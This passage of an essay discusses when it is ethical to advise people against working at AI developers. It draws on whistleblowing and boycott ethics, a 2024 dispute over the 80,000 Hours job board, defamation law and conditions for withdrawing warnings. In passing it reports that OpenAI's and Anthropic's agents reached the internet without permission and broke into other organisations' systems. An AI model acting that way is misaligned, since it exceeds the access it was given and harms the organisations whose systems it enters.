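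Private advice isn't always milder, though. A confidential message urging 300 researchers to avoid a company has many of the effects of a public warning, and the company can't respond to a message it hasn't seen. A careers organisation that silently drops a developer from its job board causes a similar problem, because readers will notice the omission and guess at the reason.

### What an outside adviser can borrow from whistleblowing

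TU Delft's teaching material sets out five conditions for whistleblowing proposed by the business ethicist Richard De George. The first is that the organisation's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public. The second is that the employee has reported the threat to her superior and concluded that he will do nothing effective. The third is that she has tried the other internal procedures, or as many as the danger to herself and others makes reasonable. The fourth is that she has evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer. The fifth is that she has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change.

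On the usual reading, an employee who meets the first three conditions may blow the whistle, and one who meets all five must. Republikein's *Corruption*, a newspaper column, also gives three conditions for permission, but Ethics Sage's *When Should You Blow the Whistle* treats all five as conditions for permission. For job advice, it makes sense to require evidence before giving any public advice. An employee may have watched the danger develop even if she can't get the documents to prove it, but an outside adviser has usually seen nothing herself and, without evidence, is passing on a rumour.

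Many business ethicists presume that whistleblowing is wrong unless something justifies it, because employees owe their employers loyalty, although CIO Wiki notes that others see a job as just an exchange of money for labour. An outside adviser owes the developer no loyalty, so she has no duty to work through its internal procedures. Contacting the company before she publishes is still useful, because its answer might show that she is wrong.

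### Whether organised refusal is private law enforcement

The philosopher Waheed Hussain argued against unrestricted consumer pressure in *Is Ethical Consumerism an Impermissible Form of Vigilantism?* (2012). He thought that choosing coffee for its price and quality is a private decision, but that using purchases to change how companies behave is an attempt to change the rules for everyone. In a democracy, he argued, such changes should go through a process in which everyone can take part. He gave the example of a rich man who bribes politicians to spend more on healthcare for the poor, and who has no right to impose the policy that way even if it is good.

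Hussain allowed such pressure only under six conditions, which Fink and Schubert quote in full in *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism*. The pressure must not take away anyone's basic liberties, and it must serve a reasonable idea of the common good. The formal democratic process must not have dealt with the issue already. The campaign must be suitably representative and deliberative, produce standards and arguments that could support future laws, and aim to raise awareness and, if necessary, get the issue onto the legislative agenda.

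His worry applies to AI, where a few organisations, some with the same donors, could influence how a powerful technology develops by steering the small number of people who know how to build it. Their opponents could use the same method, for example by urging engineers to boycott any developer that supports regulation. Anyone who thinks only the safety campaigners are entitled to do this needs a reason that doesn't assume the campaigners are right.

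Christian Barry and Kate MacDonald (2018), in *Ethical Consumerism*, defended what they called market vigilantism. Matsuo (2023), in *倫理的消費はリベラル・デモクラシーの脅威か?*, a Japanese article on whether ethical consumption threatens liberal democracy, discusses their reply to Hussain in detail. Barry and MacDonald thought Hussain had idealised legislatures. Companies lobby, donate and advertise, so consumers who act together may reduce an imbalance of power instead of creating one. They also rejected the comparison with bribery, and pointed out that asking a company to do more than the law requires doesn't overturn the law. This last point matters in California because, on a strict reading of Hussain's conditions, the passage of SB 53 might have made it wrong to press developers for anything stricter, even though SB 53 lets them choose most of their own promises.

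Barry and MacDonald accept some limits. They say people who put pressure on a company should question how reliable their own beliefs are, look for more information if it isn't hard to find, and hold back if they still lack reasonable grounds. Matsuo adds that these people should say whose interests they represent.

Fink and Schubert object to Hussain's argument on different grounds. They think a person's motive can't decide whether democratic limits apply, because ordinary shopping also changes society. On Hussain's view, a consumer could escape those limits just by ceasing to care about anyone else. The same problem would arise with jobs. An engineer who turns down a developer over pay affects its work as much as one who turns it down over safety, but only the second would have to show that he had deliberated with his fellow citizens.

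Hussain's objection seems much weaker against advice than against a boycott, because people who hear reasons remain free to reject them. The objection becomes stronger if the adviser controls something those people need. For example, a foundation that warns people about a developer and also refuses grants to anyone who has worked there is pressuring people as well as advising them.

### How job advice differs from a boycott

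Job advice has to serve the applicant as well as the public, because an applicant has more at stake than someone deciding whether to boycott a brand of coffee. An engineer who declines a job may lose a high salary, valuable training or the right to stay in the country. If she accepts because nobody warned her, she may spend years on work she comes to regret.

This makes advice easier to justify in one way, but it also limits what an adviser may do. Advice can be worth giving even if the company never changes. An applicant who learns that a developer uses contracts to silence former staff can avoid signing one, whereas a boycott that can't influence its target has lost most of its purpose. But suppose an adviser thinks a role would be good for the applicant and for the world, and wants him to refuse it so that a campaign looks bigger. She would be using him if she told him only that the company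 was unsafe. She should explain why she wants him to refuse and let him decide whether to make the sacrifice.

### Nine conditions and where they come from

There seems to be no established list of conditions for advising people not to work somewhere, so the one below is new. Most of its parts come from the work on whistleblowing and consumer pressure already described, and from three other sources. *#StopHateForProfit and the Ethics of Boycotting by Corporations* (Lechterman, Jenkins and Strawser) adapts five conditions for boycotts from the ethics of war. Beck (2018) asked boycott campaigners to be proportionate and transparent. Chris MacDonald's *Vigilantism and the Rule of Law* (2026) is about violent vigilantes, but its account of what courts do that vigilantes don't is also useful to anyone who accuses a company.

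| Condition | Main source |
|---|---|
| 1. The possible harm is serious | De George; Lechterman and colleagues on just cause |
| 2. Others can check the evidence, and it fits the strength of the claim | De George; Barry and MacDonald; Chris MacDonald on standards of proof |
| 3. The charge distinguishes this developer, or the adviser openly applies it to all | New, from the difference between relative and absolute judgements of safety |
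| 4. The jobs covered contribute to the harm | 80,000 Hours on judging by role; Lechterman and colleagues on sparing bystanders |
| 5. The advice can be expected to do more good than harm | Lechterman and colleagues on success and harm; Beck on proportionality |
| 6. Milder means have failed or are unsuitable | De George on internal reporting; Lechterman and colleagues on last resort |
| 7. The company can reply | Chris MacDonald on hearing the accused; Hussain on deliberation |
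| 8. The adviser discloses her interests | Matsuo on whose interests campaigners represent; Beck on transparency |
| 9. The advice says what would end it | Lechterman and colleagues on a path to resolution; Radzik on making amends |

Public advice must meet all nine conditions, while private advice needs only honest evidence and disclosed interests. A boycott also needs organisers who represent the people taking part. A critic who shames an employee should also be able to show what that person did wrong.

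### Testing the charge and the evidence

The condition of serious harm is easy to meet at the frontier because many developers accept that their models could contribute to mass casualties. An adviser's case therefore has to rest mainly on the other conditions. Harm short of catastrophe can also be serious enough. Grok's sexualised images of real women and children met the condition, but a dislike of the politics of Grok's developer wouldn't.

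The evidence condition is harder to meet because critics can be certain what a developer did without knowing how blameworthy it was. Chris MacDonald observes that a vigilante may be certain who killed someone but have no idea whether the crime was murder or manslaughter. Courts guard against convicting someone of the wrong crime by requiring proof of every element of the offence. In the case of AI developers, it is certain that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, but critics need separate evidence to judge whether it acted recklessly or was being honest about a promise it didn't expect to keep.

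Doubts about each element also compound. Suppose an adviser believes that a company's safeguards are poor, that this creates a severe risk, that a certain job adds to the risk, and that her warning would reduce it. If she is 80% sure of each claim and the claims are independent, she should be only about 41% sure that all four are true. She can still publish the claims she is sure of.

Some of the best evidence is confidential. If an adviser writes that she knows something alarming but can't share it, readers have only her word for it. That may be enough between friends, but it isn't enough for public advice. She could ask someone with no stake in the matter to examine the evidence and say publicly whether it supports her claim.

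The condition about rivals matters because job advice helps people choose between employers. An adviser might tell people to avoid Google DeepMind because it weakened its pledge to pause. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had weakened or voided theirs too. An applicant who knew only about Google DeepMind might move to one of the others, believing it had kept its pledge. An adviser who singles out one developer for a fault they all share should therefore say that the others share it. Concentrating on one target can still be good strategy. The Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56 targeted the buses in one city, although segregation was much more widespread.

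After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, critics called for a boycott of BP's petrol stations. Lechterman and colleagues note that the immediate harm fell on franchisees who hadn't caused the spill and couldn't prevent another. Advice against every job at an AI developer can make the same mistake by covering jobs such as protecting the model weights or cooking for staff. Critics who believe that every employee gives the developer legitimacy can meet the condition about jobs if they say so openly and explain why a security engineer's presence does more harm than her work prevents. The condition doesn't apply to warnings about how a company treats its staff, which are useful to applicants for any job.

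### Testing the effects and the procedure

In 2018, people in Seattle boycotted Chinook salmon to leave more food for endangered orcas. Experts said that regulation already kept the catch sustainable, and Lechterman and colleagues conclude that the boycott hurt local fishermen and did nothing for the orcas. Advice not to work at a developer could also fail despite good motives and a real problem, because it could drive away careful people and leave the developer with a less careful staff, a form of adverse selection.

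Preventing harm may not be the only justification for such advice. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* contrasts the view that whistleblowers should prevent harm with Davis's view, which concerns who shares the guilt. An adviser could likewise tell people that building dangerous AI is wrong, whether or not their refusal changes anything. That is a legitimate moral argument, and helping people avoid a wrong is a benefit. But sparing readers some guilt is a poor reason to give the advice if she expects it to make a catastrophe more likely.

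A letter to the company may get a problem fixed sooner than a public warning would. But if an adviser had to try everything else first, people would sign contracts before they heard the warning. De George required only as many internal steps as the danger made reasonable, and Jones, in *Whistleblowing*, excuses employees from reporting internally if they are reasonably certain that the company won't act. An adviser can go straight to the public if the company has ignored the same question from others, or if asking would expose a source.

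Before publishing, an adviser should give the developer and its employees a chance to answer the criticism. Courts let the accused know the charge and challenge witnesses partly because this prevents mistakes. A developer with a large communications department hardly needs protection, but it may know something that changes the case. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* warns that it is easier to justify acting against people in a company if we think of them as depraved, and says that giving them reasons treats them as people who can change their minds. The adviser can still publish if the company objects, or if it doesn't answer by a reasonable deadline, in which case the adviser can say so.

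Advisers may have interests to disclose, such as shares, grants, a spouse at a rival or vacancies of their own to fill. Lechterman and colleagues set a good example by disclosing that they worked as contractors for a consultancy that had advised organisations on social media advertising. Whether an adviser has a financial interest doesn't settle whether the advice is right. Someone who runs a campaign for a pause also has a stake in the answer, even if she doesn't gain financially when a developer loses staff.

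Public advice not to work at a company should state what would end it. Otherwise, a company that fixes the problem gets no credit, and applicants can't tell whether an old warning still applies. Some advisers think no company should build superintelligence, so a developer could satisfy them only by stopping. They can still meet this condition by naming the law or scientific agreement that would change their minds. They shouldn't present the advice as a response to one company's failings, because that would suggest they would withdraw it if the company improved.

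An adviser can usually fix procedural faults easily, by writing to the company, adding a disclosure or stating her terms. But if the evidence is weak or the advice would probably do harm, she shouldn't give it, even if her procedure is fair.

### When advice becomes a duty

Meeting all nine conditions makes advice permissible, not obligatory. An engineer who has studied a developer closely and concluded that nobody should work there doesn't have to campaign against it. Ethics Sage describes a standard view that people must prevent serious harm to others if they can do so without sacrificing much. A researcher who speaks out can lose her funding or her friends, so this duty may not apply to her. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same doubt about whistleblowers, who may face demotion, bullying or prison.

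The duty is stronger for someone who has important evidence that nobody else has published, or whose support would decide whether the effort succeeds. Lechterman and colleagues cite Pickard's argument that refusing to join a boycott can be wrong if the cause is urgent, many others are already taking part, and one more participant could be essential to its success. A famous researcher's participation might be essential when a junior researcher's would not be.

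Career advisers have a further duty because applicants rely on them. An organisation that lists a developer's vacancies should tell readers about any serious problems it knows of there, even if it doesn't think they should refuse the jobs. This duty can apply even when it would be wrong to advise people against working there.

### Enormous stakes and weak evidence

If a developer might help kill billions of people, demanding good evidence before warning anyone can seem absurd. People leave a building when the fire alarm sounds, even though most alarms are false.

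Decision theory supports part of this. Let *p* be the probability that a company is reckless, *B* the benefit of warning people if it is, and *H* the harm of warning them if it isn't. The warning does good on average if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, which means *p* must exceed *H* / (*B* + *H*). If the benefit is 99 times the harm, any chance of recklessness above 1% is enough.

But this assumes that a mistaken warning does little harm beyond some unfair publicity and a few unfilled posts. It could also increase the risk of catastrophe, by weakening a careful developer while a reckless one catches up. Suppose warning people about a reckless company lowers that risk by 0.01 percentage points, and warning them about a careful one raises it by the same amount. *B* and *C* are then equal, and the adviser needs to be more than 50% sure that the company is reckless. If a mistaken warning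 raises the risk by only half as much, the threshold falls to one third. The number of lives at stake multiplies both *B* and *C*, so it doesn't change how sure she needs to be.

Low standards for issuing warnings also make the warnings less effective over time. If an adviser warned people about every company that had a 10% chance of being reckless, about nine in ten of her warnings would be wrong, and applicants would soon stop listening.

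High stakes can still justify speaking early, as long as the wording reflects the doubt. On the same evidence, it may be responsible to publish "There is perhaps a 10% chance that this company is hiding a serious failure, and here is why", but not "This company is hiding a serious failure". Weak evidence can also justify milder measures that are easy to reverse, such as publishing questions for applicants to ask. But high stakes don't lower the standard of proof for shaming an individual employee, because punishing an innocent person is a grave wrong in itself. For the same reason, criminal courts don't accept weaker proof of murder than of theft just because murder is worse.

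A better version of the argument puts the burden of proof on developers. Anyone who exposes the public to a risk of death should have to show that the risk is acceptable, and no developer has done so. The critic then has to prove only this failure, not that any company is reckless. The best grade for existential safety in the AI Safety Index was a D+, which is some evidence for the critic's claim. This is probably the most serious reason to advise people against working at a lab, but it applies to every frontier developer, so it can't justify singling one out. The critic would also have to show which jobs add to the risk, and that telling people to refuse them would reduce it.

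### Silence is also a choice

An adviser who says nothing still affects what people do. If a careers organisation keeps listing a developer's jobs while it looks into a complaint, some readers will take those jobs. Courts can also do harm by not acting, and Chris MacDonald counts both convicting an innocent person and failing to convict a dangerous one as moral failures.

Anyone who demands proof for criticism of a company shouldn't recommend working there on a hunch. A job board that describes a role as valuable for safety should provide evidence and disclose its interests, just as a critic should. People still shouldn't give advice they can't support, but they can publish what they know, list the questions the company hasn't answered, or suggest terms to negotiate before signing.

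Someone who wouldn't work at a developer can also just say so. *Unethical Consumption and Obligations to Signal* (2015) argues that people who want collective action against unjust labour practices should first signal their own commitment, and that a signal requiring a moderate sacrifice is more reliable than one requiring little. A researcher who mentions that she turned down an offer shows that she has made a sacrifice, without telling others what to do.

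### People who need the job

Suppose two engineers each turn down a lab job paying $300,000 a year because an adviser they trust told them to. One takes another offer at $280,000 and loses $20,000 in the first year. The other has no second offer, spends six months finding a job at the same salary, and loses $150,000. If his visa depends on having an employer, he may have to leave the country. An influential adviser will reach many people like him and never hear from most of them.

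This objection is weaker for senior research jobs, since the candidates usually have other good offers. It is much stronger for contractors and support staff, but they contribute so little to the harm that the advice shouldn't cover them. The difficult case is a junior engineer whose only offer is a job making models more capable. His need for money doesn't make the work harmless, but the adviser can say how much harm she thinks one junior engineer does, and accept that debt or an insecure visa may be a good reason to take the job. She shouldn't hold the job against him if he later applies to a safety organisation. Groups that want people to refuse these jobs could also help make up the lost income with grants or temporary work.

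Advising people to leave a job requires a stronger case than advising them not to take one. An employee may lose shares, health insurance and colleagues, and she knows far more about her role than the adviser does. She may also be one of the few people inside who objects. A critic who names junior staff also can't control what her followers do, and public anger can target the wrong person. Chris MacDonald describes a man from Bethesda, Maryland, whom Twitter users wrongly identified from a blurry photograph as the cyclist who had attacked people in a park. He received threats, and the police sent patrol cars to his neighbourhood because they feared for his safety.

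### A strong case and a weak one

Developer A promises in its safety framework to test whether each frontier model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. Its system cards show that it released two models without doing so. Its three closest rivals ran such tests. A careers nonprofit writes to the company in March and May but gets no explanation. In June it publicly advises people not to take jobs training or launching A's models.

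An anonymous post claims that Developer B's leaders don't care about safety. A well-known researcher with 200,000 followers repeats the claim and adds that B has dropped its pause commitment, as have three of its rivals. She writes that nobody should work there in any job and that those who do should be ashamed.

| Condition | Advice against Developer A | Advice against Developer B |
|---|---|---|
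| Serious harm | Met | Met |
| Evidence | Met: A's own documents | Not met: one anonymous claim, and one fact that proves less than she says |
| Charge and rivals | Met: the rivals ran the tests | Not met: the rivals dropped the commitment too |
| Jobs | Met: only training and launches | Not met: every job |
| More good than harm | Plausible but uncertain | Doubtful: careful staff are the likeliest to leave |
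| Milder means | Met: two letters | Not met: she never asked |
| Reply | Met: A had two chances to answer, and the nonprofit offers to print any reply | Not met |
| Interests | Met: it discloses a donor with shares in a rival | Not met: her start-up is hiring the same engineers |
| End | Met: an outside evaluator confirms the tests for A's next two models | Not met |

The nonprofit's case is weakest on what its advice would achieve. If A has dozens of good applicants for every junior post, the advice may only change which of them A hires. The case would be stronger if the nonprofit concentrated on the few senior people who can run A's largest training runs and would be hard to replace, and weaker if it extended the advice to A's security engineers.

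A's reply could also change the advice. Suppose the company finally answers that both models were too weak to help anyone make a weapon, and an outside evaluator agrees. A would still have broken its promise, but the nonprofit could no longer say that these releases had endangered the public. The nonprofit should correct that claim and consider whether the broken promise alone justifies advising people to refuse jobs there. Whatever it decides, it should tell applicants who ask about A that the tests were missing.

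The researcher who criticised B may turn out to be right about its leaders, but she had no good reason to be so sure when she wrote. She could have asked B about the claim, told her followers that it was unconfirmed and suggested questions for applicants to ask. If she thinks people should refuse jobs at companies that drop a pause commitment, she can make that argument against all four companies, limit it to jobs that make their models more capable, and mention that she is hiring.

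## Wording the advice, hearing the reply and withdrawing it

An adviser with good grounds for a warning can still word it too broadly, publish it without asking the developer for its side, or leave it up long after the facts have changed. A 2024 dispute over the 80,000 Hours job board raised all three problems.

### The dispute over OpenAI's vacancies

On 3 July 2024 Raymond Arnold, writing online as Raemon (2024), in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, asked 80,000 Hours and similar organisations to stop listing jobs at OpenAI. He gave four grounds:

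- OpenAI had broken its promise of compute to the superalignment team.
- Its secret non-disparagement agreements had made it hard for outsiders to learn what was happening there.
- Helen Toner, a former board member, said Sam Altman had misled the board, including about the company's formal safety processes.
- Several former employees had said, some publicly and some to Arnold in private, that OpenAI's safety culture was not on track to handle AGI.

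Arnold thought a few people with unusual skill and a good understanding of OpenAI might do some good there, but that a job board shouldn't steer people who lacked both toward the company.

His first two grounds were the easiest for readers to check. The third relied on one side's account of a boardroom fight, and the fourth partly on conversations that readers couldn't see. OpenAI's leaders had already answered similar criticism from Jan Leike, who had led the superalignment team. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model, and that it was fine if this delayed releases. In the passages Axios quoted, they described OpenAI's intentions but didn't explain what had happened to the promised compute.

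The four grounds also don't count equally against every job. A shortage of compute is a good reason for a safety researcher to stay away, but it hardly affects someone who protects model weights. Arnold accepted that the case for security jobs was somewhat plausible and said he had no decisive argument against it.

Arnold hadn't shown his post to the other parties first, because he had found discussing such matters privately "more paralyzing than helpful". The job board's manager replied in the comments. He agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative but said the board didn't endorse organisations. About a month earlier, the board had cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, a small share of the jobs the company advertised. As recently as that February, a colleague of the manager had defended listing some non-safety jobs at AI developers. If Arnold had asked before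 publishing, he could have based his post on the narrower list.

The manager defended the security jobs as useful even at a reckless company. Arnold set those aside and asked about the safety jobs, and how 80,000 Hours would know if OpenAI labelled ordinary product work "alignment". He thought there was a 60% chance that one listed research job was mostly capability work. The manager relied on OpenAI's descriptions of its teams, but said it would count against listing a team's jobs if the team published no relevant safety research within about a year, or changed its stated goal to focus less on safety. Outsiders can check both, although a team could publish relevant safety research while getting much less compute than it needed.

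Critics also objected to the wording. The board's description of OpenAI had said only that the company was the subject of "news stories relating to their safety work", which one critic thought made a wave of departures sound positive. The manager admitted neglecting the text and changed it. A critic called the new version better but still insufficient.

### Whether readers take a listing as approval

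Several people in the discussion thought no disclaimer could solve the problem. One argued that anybody who learns about OpenAI only from a job board is unlikely to contribute much to safety there. On this view, the listing mainly sways people who already know the company but are undecided, because they trust 80,000 Hours. A disclaimer might even make the job more attractive, since readers could assume that 80,000 Hours would list such a risky employer only if the opportunity were exceptional.

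The first part of this argument is too strong, because someone can know all about OpenAI without knowing which of its vacancies bear on severe risks. The second part seems right. 80,000 Hours now states on its job board that a listing endorses the role and not the organisation, but it also calls a listing a positive signal. Many casual visitors will probably not distinguish between endorsing a role and endorsing the employer. One commenter said he would think better of the board's approach if a survey found that fewer than 10% of visitors saw a listing as an endorsement of the employer. Nobody in the discussion cited such a survey, and 80,000 Hours could run one cheaply.

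The same commenter suggested splitting the board into two sections, one for organisations that 80,000 Hours is happy to support and one for useful jobs anywhere else. This would make the distinction visible to people who never read the explanations.

### What the board lists in late 2026

80,000 Hours still lists the jobs, but its warnings are now much blunter. Its page on Anthropic, dated 24 November 2026, lists 38 jobs in safety, policy and security, although the text may be from March. On that page, 80,000 Hours accuses the frontier companies of "gambling with our future" by speeding towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It tells readers to take a safety job at a frontier company only if they have a confident case for the job's impact compared with their other options, and have discussed that case with other people.

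On 13 March 2026 the board listed 30 jobs of the same kinds at OpenAI. 80,000 Hours said it had concerns about the company's safety record and did "not recommend almost any roles" there. It kept these 30 because OpenAI might create AGI within a decade, which could make safety and security work there extremely important. The number of listings may have changed since the summer's incidents.

In its warnings, the board asks applicants to do much more checking than its own staff do. 80,000 Hours says its staff normally spend less than a minute on each vacancy when they know the employer and type of job well. That may be enough to find vacancies, but it isn't enough to establish whether a particular team has the authority and compute it needs.

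Removing the jobs without explanation wouldn't have told readers much either. 80,000 Hours asks readers to treat a job's absence from its board as neutral, because the board omits many good jobs. If 80,000 Hours drops OpenAI entirely because of the company's conduct, it will have to state that reason.

### Four ways to present the same employer

| Response | Evidence that supports it | Main weakness |
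|---|---|---|
| Neutral listing | The adviser has checked the employer and found no serious problem that applicants need to know about | Readers may take it as approval |
| Listing with a warning | Serious, dated problems, but the job may still do more good than harm | Readers may skip the warning, or it may become outdated |
| Certain roles only | Some jobs reduce risk even if the company is careless, and others depend on its conduct | A job title may not match the work |
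| Recommendation against all jobs | Even safety and security staff can't do useful work there, or their presence does more harm than their work prevents | It may drive away the most careful applicants |

A neutral listing is hard to justify for any frontier developer in late 2026, given the incident records and the low grades for existential safety. It is also hard to write. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* mostly describes the duties of an OpenAI job, but it also classes the job as "Direct high impact on an important cause", which is a recommendation.

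A warning can also get lost when somebody else republishes the vacancy. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, which says it gets most of its entries from 80,000 Hours and another careers organisation, Probably Good, listed an OpenAI safety job in August 2026, *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*. An adviser who shares listings should put the warning in the job description, so that anyone who copies the description copies the warning too.

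Arnold's evidence best supports the middle two responses together, which is roughly what 80,000 Hours chose. The broken promise on compute was a strong reason to warn safety researchers, and the secret agreements were a reason to warn everyone. Neither showed that security work at OpenAI was useless. To recommend against all jobs there, an adviser would need evidence of something worse, such as managers repeatedly overruling security staff, or would have to argue openly that every employee strengthens a company that shouldn't exist.

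### One warning, written twice

Suppose an adviser posts this after OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026:

> Don't work for OpenAI. It fires anyone who raises safety concerns, and its leaders don't care if AI kills us all.

The warning covers every job, including those that protect the public. It is wrong to say "anyone", because many people have raised concerns and kept their jobs. 394 people from OpenAI signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter alone, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to the company's oversight bodies. The adviser also presents a disputed motive as a fact, claims to know what the leaders feel, and gives no date.

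A corrected version, by an imaginary adviser, might read:

> As of 15 December 2026, I advise people not to take jobs at OpenAI whose main purpose is to make its models more capable. This doesn't cover security or safety research, but I advise applicants for those jobs to ask for written rules on talking to outside evaluators. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says one of its teams had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission in late May. Shortly before 8 October, it dismissed three safety researchers. They say it punished them for speaking out or for working with outsiders. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information, and denies that safety concerns were the reason. I don't know who is right about the dismissals. I infer that OpenAI is building agents faster than it can supervise them, and that its staff may now hesitate to ask outsiders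 for help. I give the same advice about capability jobs at Anthropic, whose agents also broke into other organisations' systems. I work for a nonprofit that tries to hire the same researchers. I sent OpenAI this text two weeks ago and will add any reply. I will review this advice by 15 June 2027.

OpenAI can now dispute a particular fact, or accept the facts and dispute the inference. An applicant who thinks the summer's incidents were normal early problems can reject the advice without having to decide whether the adviser is honest.

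The second version is also far longer, and people who share it may quote only its first sentence. That sentence has to be accurate by itself, so it names the jobs. The disclosure belongs next to the advice for the same reason. 80,000 Hours discloses Holden Karnofsky's connections to its largest funder and to Anthropic in a footnote to its career review, but not in the short warning on its Anthropic page.

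### What a reply should change

A company's reply may correct a fact, offer another explanation or just express good intentions. An adviser should publish all three kinds of reply, but only the first two are reasons to change the advice.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI, replying to the three researchers, said it agreed with their recommendations and was still committed to outside evaluators. This partly answers their fear that it would cut ties with METR, and its November agreement with METR answers that fear better. But OpenAI's explanation for the dismissals included nothing readers could check. Mikita Balesni, one of the three, invited the company to write to them with specific concerns.

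The imaginary adviser shouldn't treat OpenAI's silence on the details as an admission, because employers often have legal and privacy reasons not to discuss a dismissal. She should report the denial, say which question it leaves open, and give advice that doesn't depend on the answer. If OpenAI later produced evidence of a serious leak, she would need to add it and reconsider what she inferred about staff, but her point about supervising agents would still hold.

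### Facts, opinions and defamation law

The distinction between facts and inferences also matters legally. In the United States, someone who sues for defamation generally has to show that the defendant was at fault in publishing a false statement of fact that harmed their reputation. Public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Courts often treat prominent companies and their chief executives as public figures. A junior employee is usually a private person and can often win by proving only negligence, which is another reason not to name one.

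A statement that begins "in my opinion" can still be defamatory if it implies a false fact, as the US Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990). For example, "In my opinion, the head of safety faked the tests" implies that the speaker knows of facts that support the accusation. The law generally protects a speaker who states true facts and draws a harsh conclusion from them, unless she also implies other damaging facts that turn out to be false.

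The law in England and Wales is less favourable to critics in one important way, because under the Defamation Act 2013 a defendant who relies on the truth of a statement must prove that it is substantially true. Honest opinion is a separate defence. It protects a statement of opinion that indicates its basis, at least in general terms, if an honest person could have held that opinion on the facts that existed at the time. The defence fails if the defendant didn't really hold the opinion. A company that trades for profit must also show that the statement has caused it serious financial loss, or is likely to.

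In both places, repeating someone else's false accusation can be defamatory even if the speaker names the source. Advisers should be especially careful when they shorten a quotation. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, which OpenAI denies. An adviser who wrote "OpenAI fired them for prioritising safety" would be stating Balesni's belief as fact. The rules differ between US states and between countries, so anyone planning to accuse a named person of misconduct should consult a lawyer first.

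### Terms that a company can't meet for show

Arnold wanted OpenAI to have a way back into good standing but found it hard to describe one. He said "mere words" would no longer reassure him because its leaders had broken several commitments, and he wouldn't put much weight on an apology from Altman. He didn't trust most actions either, because he expected OpenAI to do the minimum needed to look good if it created another superalignment team or promised to take part in evaluations. He wanted the company to make sacrifices that it would be very unlikely to make if it were still exploiting people's trust. His clearest example was Altman's departure, which he admitted was unrealistic.

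A costly action can be much stronger evidence of reform than an apology if unreformed companies rarely take it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an adviser thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has really reformed. If a reformed company would apologise 95% of the time and an unreformed one 80% of the time, an apology raises her estimate only to about 23%. If a reformed company would take some costly action 50% of the time and an unreformed one 5% of the time, seeing that action raises her estimate from 20% to about 71%.

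Now suppose a reformed company would replace its chief executive 2% of the time and an unreformed one 0.2% of the time. The replacement would be just as informative as the costly action, because a reformed company is also ten times as likely to make it. But 98% of reformed companies would never meet that condition, so the warning would almost never end. A good condition has to be hard for an unreformed company to meet and reasonably easy for a reformed one.

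In its general advice to applicants, 80,000 Hours recommends looking for big expenditures and other costly investments as signs of a company's plans. But cost alone isn't enough, because a developer might spend heavily on protecting model weights purely to keep its trade secrets. That would reduce the risk of theft without showing that the developer would ever delay a release.

The adviser can make conditions harder to fake by asking what a team does instead of whether it exists, having an outsider check, and requiring the change to last. For example, the imaginary adviser above could promise to withdraw her warning about OpenAI if the company meets two conditions for 12 months. First, it must monitor all internal runs of its most capable agents, and an outside evaluator must be free to choose which records to check and to publish the result. Second, it must publish rules on how staff may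 consult outsiders, and the evaluator must ask staff confidentially whether managers follow them.

OpenAI could meet these conditions and still neglect something else, so the adviser should say that meeting them ends this warning, without suggesting that the company is then safe. If a different problem appears, she can issue a new warning based on the facts of that problem. Adding conditions to the old warning after the company has met the original ones would give other developers a reason not to try to meet theirs.

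### Review dates and corrections

The adviser should correct a false statement as soon as she learns of it. If the statement was true but the company has since changed, she should withdraw the advice and keep the original facts on record. If she doesn't distinguish between the two cases, a company could erase its history by improving, or she could present her own mistake as the company's progress.

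Even careful advice goes out of date if it has no review date. In September 2026, 80,000 Hours still told readers in its career review that AI Lab Watch "continually assesses" developers, a year after that site's creator had stopped maintaining it. Warnings can also disappear by accident. Before the dispute with Arnold, 80,000 Hours removed the links from its listings to its advice on AI companies while changing a database, and noticed only when a critic complained. An adviser who misses a review date should mark the warning as unreviewed.

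A correction should reach the same people as the original, so an adviser who announced a warning in a newsletter should announce the correction there too, with an equally clear headline. A note at the bottom of an old web page isn't enough. This is a reason to be careful with posts that might spread widely, because an adviser can't count on a correction reaching as many people. Jacob Coxon's criticism of OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, got more than 150 million views, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026).

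### Public calls in 2026

Coxon accused two named companies of racing towards superintelligence. In the passages quoted in Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), he explained why he left but didn't tell colleagues to follow him. He distinguished one company's faults from the other's, which many critics fail to do, but he gave few facts that outsiders could check. He said that rushing to solve alignment would need "extraordinary confidence" that no better path exists, but otherwise gave no sign of what would change his mind. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who shared much of his alarm, added that he thought the risk from present models was low. An applicant who saw only Coxon's post could easily have missed this distinction between present and future models.

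Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, appealed directly to its employees. The Indian Express quotes her as warning that the three would not be the last unless staff "take a stand now". She asked them to resist and not to resign. Her personal stake was obvious. But she also wrote that others had been pushed out in suspicious circumstances, and in the quoted post she gave no names or dates that would let readers check this claim or OpenAI answer it.

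Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours came closer to the corrected warning in November, when he criticised Anthropic over a draft federal law it had been promoting privately. He wrote that under the draft only the Commerce Secretary could seek a federal order to stop a dangerous training run, that one court in Washington would decide, and that each order would expire after 45 days. He said Anthropic probably feared giving a hostile administration too much discretion, and reported that the company had promised to rewrite part of the text. He admitted that one of the clauses he disliked had no effect as drafted. He asked Anthropic's staff to oppose the proposal and suggested a remedy that people could check, such as letting state attorneys general go to the same court.

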